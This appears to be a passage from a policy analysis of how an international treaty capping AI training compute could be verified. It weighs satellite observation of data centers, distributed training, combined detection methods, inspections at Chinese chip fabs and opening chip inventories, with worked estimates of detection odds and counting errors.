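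The same trend brings dangerous training runs below the size that verifiers can detect. If a government wants to prevent anyone from training a model that needs 10^27 FLOP today, a violator with one year to train it would need 80,000 H100-equivalents starting now, about 27,000 starting in one year, 8,900 in two and 3,000 in three. The number needed falls below 10,000 in slightly less than two years. After that, the government could still lower the legal limit to keep up with the trend, but verifiers could no longer rely on satellites to enforce it.

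More efficient chips would make the problem worse, but only if the violator could get them. Performance per watt has grown about 1.6-fold a year. Together with better algorithms, that would let a site of the same power do 4.8 times as much useful training after one year and 23 times as much after two. A training run that initially needed 80 MW would then need about 3.5 MW. If monitoring of chip factories worked, a hidden site would keep its old chips and only the algorithms would improve. Domestic production outside that monitoring would give a hidden site better chips as well as more of them.

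Growth in training compute and better algorithms have driven AI progress. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the compute used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. Algorithms have added a threefold annual gain, so what developers call effective compute has grown about twelvefold a year. A freeze on the size of training runs would stop the growth in compute but not the gain from algorithms, unless the treaty also restricted research.

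The threefold trend may not continue under a treaty. It comes from a period when companies could test new ideas on ever larger clusters. Some improvements may be useful only at a large scale, so they would help a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips less than the average suggests. With fewer legal experiments, researchers would probably also make fewer discoveries. No one has tested how much of the trend would remain.

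The proposals differ on how to handle research. Scher and colleagues would ban some work on algorithms and enforce the ban partly through interviews and whistleblowers. The AI Futures Project would require companies to publish their research and have most progress come from larger training runs. It reasons that a covert project would get the published algorithms but not the chips. Critics of Plan A reply that the research community might still find and publish a method efficient enough to make small clusters dangerous. *Introducing Plan A* concedes that agreements of this kind become impossible once academic hardware is enough to train a dangerous system. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend studying how far research bans could slow the decline in the computing needed to train such a system, since verification may depend on it.

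### Training across several sites

Developers usually train a large model in one place because the chips have to exchange huge amounts of data. In the simplest arrangement, each group of chips works on a different part of the training data, and all the groups combine their results after every step. Newer methods let each group take many steps alone before exchanging a summary of what has changed, so the groups can be much farther apart.

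Clark (2025) reported in *Import AI 398* that researchers at Google DeepMind had cut the bandwidth needed for training across separate data centers by a factor of 100. For example, a model might have 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), each stored in two bytes. Sending them all every ten seconds would take a connection of 160 gigabits per second. A hundredfold saving would reduce that to 1.6 gigabits per second, which an ordinary commercial fiber connection can provide.

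This weakens Scher and Thiergart's proposal to keep chips in small groups with slow outside connections. If training needs a hundredth of the bandwidth, the cap on the speed of those connections would have to be about a hundred times lower to have the same effect. A low enough cap would interfere with permitted uses.

Spreading a training run across sites has other drawbacks, even when the sites need less bandwidth. Each site has to hold its own working copy of the model, so a small site may not have enough memory for a large model. An agreement could therefore set a threshold for a cluster's total memory as well as its speed. The copies also diverge between exchanges, which can make the model worse or force the developer to train for longer. Fast sites may have to wait for slow ones. If these losses added 20 percent to the computing needed, a one-year run to 10^27 FLOP would take 96,000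 H100-equivalents instead of 80,000.

Having more sites also gives verifiers more chances to find one. With the clusters of 5,000 chips that Scher and Thiergart have in mind, a one-year run to 10^27 FLOP would need 16 sites, even without any losses. If verifiers had the same independent chance of finding each one, the chance of finding at least one would be:

*1 − (1 − chance of finding one site)^(number of sites)*

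If verifiers had a 10 percent chance of finding each site, they would find at least one of the 16 about 81 percent of the time. That would fall to 56 percent if the chance per site were 5 percent, and to 15 percent if it were 1 percent. Finding one site could also lead investigators to the others through shared suppliers, staff or network connections. Spreading a run across small sites therefore protects a violator only if each site is very hard to find.

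Distributed training matters most under a loose limit. Breaking a limit of 10^25 FLOP takes about 800 H100-equivalents running for a year, which draw less than 1 MW even at a single site. Breaking a 10^24 limit takes about 80. Neither violator would gain much from spreading the chips across several sites, so progress in distributed training mainly makes it harder to verify looser limits, which site observation could otherwise verify.

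### Combining several detection methods

Several methods can together find most hidden sites even if each one misses many. If three methods each find half of all hidden sites, and their failures are independent, the chance that all three miss a site is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 percent, so together they find 87.5 percent. Koopmanschap and Barten also say that combining independent methods raises the chance of detection.

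The methods for finding data centers are only partly independent. Daylight images, thermal images and electricity records all depend on how much power the computers use, so a site small enough to escape one may well escape the others. Even whistleblowers and purchase records are less likely to reveal a small site, because it has fewer employees and receives fewer deliveries.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose some share of hidden sites is invisible to all three methods. Each method still finds half of the total, and the methods are independent for the sites that remain:

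| Sites invisible to all three methods | Sites found by at least one method |
|---|---|
| none | 87.5 percent |
| 20 percent | 76 percent |
| 40 percent | 60 percent |
| 50 percent | 50 percent |

In the last row, all three methods find the same sites, so the second and third add nothing. A payment record or an informant would add more, because either could reveal a site that cameras would miss.

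The chance that at least one of the three methods detects a site also falls quickly as sites get smaller. If each method's chance drops from 50 to 20 percent, the three together find 49 percent of sites, even if they are fully independent. At 5 percent each, they find 14 percent. Adding methods can therefore somewhat reduce the size of the smallest detectable site, but it can't make up for methods that rarely detect sites that small.

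Finding 87.5 percent of hidden sites also requires verifiers to investigate every building that any method flags. If each method wrongly flags one building in a thousand, verifiers in a country with a million buildings would have about 3,000 false leads. They could instead investigate only the buildings flagged by at least two methods. If the methods' errors were independent, this would leave about three false leads, but verifiers would find only half of the hidden sites. In practice there would be more than three false leads, because several methods can wrongly flag the same building, such as a bitcoin mine.

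Verifiers can also search repeatedly, and a slow violation gives them more time. If they had a 25 percent chance each year of finding a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, they would have a 90 percent chance of finding it during the eight years it needs to reach 10^27 FLOP. The same site needs only three days to reach 10^24 FLOP, so they would have to find it while it was being built or before it began training. Repeated searches help less if the same methods would miss the site every year.

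## Proposals for changing over from chip counts to site observation

None of the proposals discussed so far covers a country whose chip production outsiders can no longer count. But Scher and Thiergart explain in an appendix why they prioritize chips, and some of their reasons don't depend on who owns the fabs.

### The case for tracking chips, and how domestic fabs change it

Scher and Thiergart want verifiers to watch both chips and data centers. They think watching data centers alone may be enough when the parties are not very adversarial, for example when a government regulates its own companies, but they expect it to fail against a determined state.

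Their first reason is that distributed training would force verifiers to find small sites as well as large ones. Splitting a run across 20 data centers might cost 30 percent more than running it in one, which they consider well within a state's budget. Harack and colleagues similarly assume that distributed training will work with little loss, and conclude that rules must cover small data centers too. This reason applies equally to imported and domestic chips.

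They also argue that small sites are easy to hide, because AI chips look much like other computer hardware and a state could use air-cooled chips or disguise the cooling equipment. But they say a state could probably hide each cluster "if they have the chips to begin with", and chip accounting is supposed to keep it from having them. A country with its own fabs may well have the chips anyway. Sites would still be hard to find, but the argument would no longer be a reason to think that tracking chips is easier.

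As their one exception, Scher and Thiergart think searching for data centers may be effective if only those with more than 50,000 chips matter. A one-year training run of 10^27 FLOP needs about 80,000 H100-equivalents at the slower of the two training speeds used earlier. The exception therefore covers the loosest limits, provided the violator keeps its chips in one place.

Another reason is that chips are closer to what the agreement regulates. If countries had to declare every data center above 5 MW, they would have to include classified government networks and many buildings with no AI chips. Inspectors would end up looking for AI chips anyway. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80 percent of data centers' power went to work other than AI. That figure is probably outdated, since Rystad Energy expects AI and other high-performance computing to account for 39 percent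 of China's data center capacity by the end of 2026.

The argument holds no matter who makes the chips. However, a verifier who can't count a country's chips may have to check its ordinary data centers, causing the political problems that Scher and Thiergart hoped to avoid.

Only their last reason, the narrow supply chain, depends on where the chips come from. They count fewer than 20 fabs that matter for AI chips. A foreign verifier benefits because there are so few and because friendly governments control them. Friendly governments don't control the fabs in China's own industry, but there are still few of them, because SMIC makes the country's most advanced processors and CXMT and XMC supply the high-bandwidth memory.

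A few large fabs would be fairly easy to monitor if China agreed. Scher and Thiergart estimate that inspectors, cameras, staff interviews and stock audits could be in place at fabs within a year. They assume political will like that in the United States after the September 11 attacks, and report low confidence in most of their feasibility estimates. Secret fabs would be a smaller worry. Koopmanschap and Barten expect them to become feasible only if the limit falls far enough for simpler chips to matter, and even then to be easier to find than hidden data centers.

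### A search that ends and a search that continues

Verifiers can eventually stop searching for hidden sites if they track every new chip, but not if some escape. The following example uses invented figures. A country makes a million H100-equivalents a year, and verifiers can count them to within 5 percent. A government that knew this could divert 50,000 a year without making the count look wrong, enough for five sites of 10,000 each. Suppose it also had ten such sites when the agreement began, and verifiers find a quarter of all hidden sites each year. On average, this many would remain:

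| Time since the agreement began | Hidden sites if verifiers track every new chip | Hidden sites if 5 percent of new chips escape |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 |
| 1 year | 7.5 | 11.3 |
| 2 years | 5.6 | 12.2 |
| 5 years | 2.4 | 13.8 |
| 10 years | 0.6 | 14.7 |

In the last column, the number levels off where verifiers find as many sites each year as the government adds:

*long-run hidden sites = new sites per year × (1 − share found per year) ÷ share found per year*

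In this example, the formula gives 15 sites with 150,000 H100-equivalents, almost twice what a one-year run to 10^27 FLOP needs. To keep the hidden stock below 80,000, verifiers would have to find 38 percent of hidden sites every year. If production doubled and the counting error stayed at 5 percent, they would have to find 56 percent. The model leaves out chip aging, which would help verifiers because AI chips typically last only a few years, according to Scher and colleagues.

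In the same example, to prevent a country from diverting enough chips in one year for a one-year run, a production count could be off by no more than 8 percent under a limit of 10^27 FLOP. The allowed error falls to 0.08 percent under a limit of 10^25 and to 0.008 percent, or 80 chips in a million, under 10^24. Inspectors inside a factory can follow each chip whatever the limit, but an outside estimate of a fab's output becomes less useful as the limit falls, as satellite images do.

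Even an error of 5 percent would be a large improvement over ChinaTalk's estimate for domestic Chinese chips, which could be off by roughly 30 percent in either direction.

### Four designs for a country with its own fabs

The first two designs in the table come from the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The other two are inferences that use parts of published proposals but leave out the production controls that normally go with them.

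| Design | Consent it needs | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors at domestic fabs | Lasting access to a few factories | Working chips written off as scrap, and chips hidden before the agreement |
| Halt at fabs that verifiers can't monitor | A promise to stop production, and access to any fab that keeps making other chips | Existing chips, and AI chips made secretly on lines that stay open |
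| Opening inventory, then site observation | One thorough round of records and inspections | Later chips installed at small sites |
| Site observation alone, with a looser limit | No access, only a promise not to interfere with satellites | Small or scattered sites, the type of chip and what it computes |

**Inspectors at domestic fabs** would need access to the fewest buildings. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests they check either that a fab makes no more chips than agreed or that it makes only approved designs. They would have to watch the testing and make sure the fab destroyed the rejects, as well as count wafers, because a fab could report working dies as scrap. At the 35 percent yield calculated earlier for an Ascend 950 die, 65 of every 100 dies are scrap. If a fab falsely wrote off another five, it could hide one in seven of its working dies.

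The draft treaty would also allow a cap on each year's AI chip production. Scher and colleagues propose this so that a country can't build up a large stock of chips and then leave the agreement, but a cap would also make counting errors smaller. A 5 percent error on 200,000 chips is 10,000 chips, a fifth of the error in the example above.

China would have another reason to keep inspectors out of its fabs. The fabs' records would show which machines and materials limit China's output, and an American government could use that information to tighten export controls. An agreement could restrict who sees the records, but China would have to trust that restriction while the United States was still trying to slow its chip industry.

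**A halt to production** would be fairly easy to check if the whole fab closed. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests using satellite images and electricity monitoring. But a fab that stopped making AI chips and kept making phone processors would look much the same from outside. Scher and colleagues concede that even a complete ban on new AI chips would need some monitoring of fabs, to confirm that they had closed or were making only other products. A government that refused inspectors would therefore have to close production lines that its phone makers also need.

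Besides stopping production that verifiers can't monitor, the draft treaty would require both the United States and China to approve any sale of equipment for making AI chips, even within one country. A Chinese toolmaker, for example, would need American consent to supply a Chinese fab. Scher and colleagues treat equipment more strictly than chips because a fab can produce for many years, and a country might build one under the agreement and then withdraw. It is hard to imagine China accepting this unless its leaders feared AI as much as Scher and his colleagues do.

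**An opening inventory followed by site observation** would need the most cooperation at the start. To locate existing chips, the draft treaty calls for the previous few years' sales records from chipmakers, including Huawei, and from companies that build servers. Foreign inspectors would check samples of those records. After 100 days, international verification would shift to satellite monitoring, regular inspections and interviews, mainly to detect secret government projects. The treaty assumes that inspectors are also monitoring the fabs, without which the inventory would soon be out of date.

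*Chip Briefing's Weekly* (2026) quotes a New York Times article in which Epoch AI expects the world's stock of AI chips to double roughly every nine months. At that rate, the stock would grow by more than a third during the 120 days that the draft treaty allows for the first register. Nine months after a complete inventory, half the world's chips would be missing from it. China's stock may grow at a different rate, but its register would also become outdated.

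The inventory would also have to cover unfinished chips. Epoch AI assumes that each chip takes five months to make. At that rate, a country that makes a million H100-equivalents a year would have about 400,000 unfinished in its factories on the opening day. If inspectors counted only installed chips, the country could later finish the ones in its factories and send them to hidden sites.

**Site observation alone** would require the least from the host but could not enforce a limit on training. Harack and colleagues explain that unilateral methods can show roughly what another state is investing in computing and power, but cannot reliably show what its computers are doing. Huawei's Horinger campus could exceed 10^25 FLOP within days without any change visible in satellite images. The parties would have to limit something visible instead, such as the total power capacity of their large data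 centers.

Arms control offers precedents for choosing a limit that the parties can check. Scher and colleagues point out that the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. SALT I, the 1972 US-Soviet agreement, froze the number of missile launchers, which were large enough to count from orbit. A cap on data center power would be a similar compromise. However, as chips became more efficient, the parties would have to keep lowering the cap just to hold computing steady.

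Of the four proposals, putting inspectors at domestic fabs would most reduce the later search for data centers. If China refused inspectors, an opening inventory would be the next best choice, but only under a loose limit. Under a limit of 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP, a violator could almost immediately get enough new chips to exceed it, and could run them at sites too small for satellites to find reliably.

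### A possible order of steps

The draft treaty includes a staged path from early disclosures to full verification, which Scher and colleagues call hypothetical rather than a recommendation. The path ends with monitoring of chip production and does not cover a move away from it, so the sequence below is an inference from the published methods.

Verifiers could begin by recording imported chips while the sellers still have good data. Nvidia had about a third of the Chinese market in the first half of 2026, so its records would cover a large share of recent sales. These records become less useful as buyers resell chips and old ones wear out. The US government could also do more to track chips after export. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), from the American think tank IAPS, describes ways to check that chips remain in authorized places. But it reports that the Bureau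 of Industry and Security, which administers the export controls, struggles to carry out even its existing checks because of a small budget and outdated technology.

Records of chipmaking machines may be more valuable because they help outsiders estimate what China can produce later. The US House Select Committee on the CCP found that China is still the largest market for chipmaking equipment, and that gaps in controls on after-sale servicing let Chinese fabs keep restricted machines running. The committee treats these gaps as a weakness in American policy, but they are useful to a verifier because a company that services a machine can learn where it is and whether it still works. Tighter controls would slow China's production but could also cut off this information.

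The next step would be to test satellite estimates against sites with known chip counts. Scher and colleagues recommend funding trial verification projects that use satellite data or other open sources. In their staged path, the United States and China would also exchange confidential information each year on the location, capacity and hardware of data centers that run their most consequential AI systems. Analysts could estimate the number of chips at each site before seeing the other side's figures, then compare the two.

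A useful test would include sites with Ascend chips as well as Nvidia's, since a method that works on data centers in Texas may not work on those in Inner Mongolia. It should also include warehouses and ordinary data centers, to measure how often analysts wrongly flag them. It would need many sites, because even a perfect score on a small sample is weak evidence that the method works.

Verifiers could then rely more on site observation as the error in the production count grew. One reasonable point for the change is when the possible error in a single year's output exceeds what a violator would need:

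*annual production × counting error > chips needed for a one-year run*

For the loosest limit, 10^27 FLOP, chip counts are too imprecise once their error exceeds 80,000 H100-equivalents. With inspectors at the fabs and an error of 5 percent, a country would reach that threshold by making 1.6 million H100-equivalents a year. Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei in 2026 is about 880,000, and its deliberately optimistic scenario for 2030 is at least 12 million. Without inspectors, a 30 percent error on the 2026 figure would be about 260,000, which is already over the threshold. Unless China opens its fabs to inspectors, chip counts are therefore too imprecise even for this limit, and a gradual changeover to site observation would start late.

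Scher and colleagues warn that a staged search for existing chips may give states more opportunity to hide them and set up secret data centers. A long trial period before the agreement would create the same opportunity, and each government would also learn which sites the other's analysts tend to miss. To limit what governments learn, the parties could keep the results of individual estimates secret and share only the overall error rate.

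### What the same problem looks like from China

China has never had the advantage in counting chips that the United States would lose. Most chips for American companies come from fabs in Taiwan, and most of their high-bandwidth memory comes from South Korea. China has no authority over either, and it can't demand Nvidia's sales records. From the start of an agreement, it would depend on American declarations, its own observation and whatever inspections the United States and its partners allowed.

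China would also have far more chips to account for. If the world's 20 million H100-equivalents doubled every nine months, about 30 million more would be added within a year, most of them outside China. A 5 percent error in counting the new chips would leave 1.5 million in doubt, nearly as many as ChinaTalk estimates are in China. Scher and colleagues expect each side to assume that the other is hiding chips, and China would have more reason to worry because it would have more chips to count.

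Site observation would suit China better than chip accounting. China has hundreds of satellites of its own, and its analysts can compare the images with permits and announcements that American companies publish. American analysts can find much less about Chinese sites. This difference could help the two governments agree that China would open its fabs in return for access to the factories that make American chips and the records of their sales.

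China would probably want inspections at TSMC as part of any such bargain, which raises the question of Taiwan's status. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan make a commitment on AI chips modeled on the one it has made on nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Beijing claims Taiwan as its territory, so Taiwan's government might accept international inspectors but refuse Chinese ones. China would then have to decide whether to trust the international inspectors' count of the chips that matter most to it.
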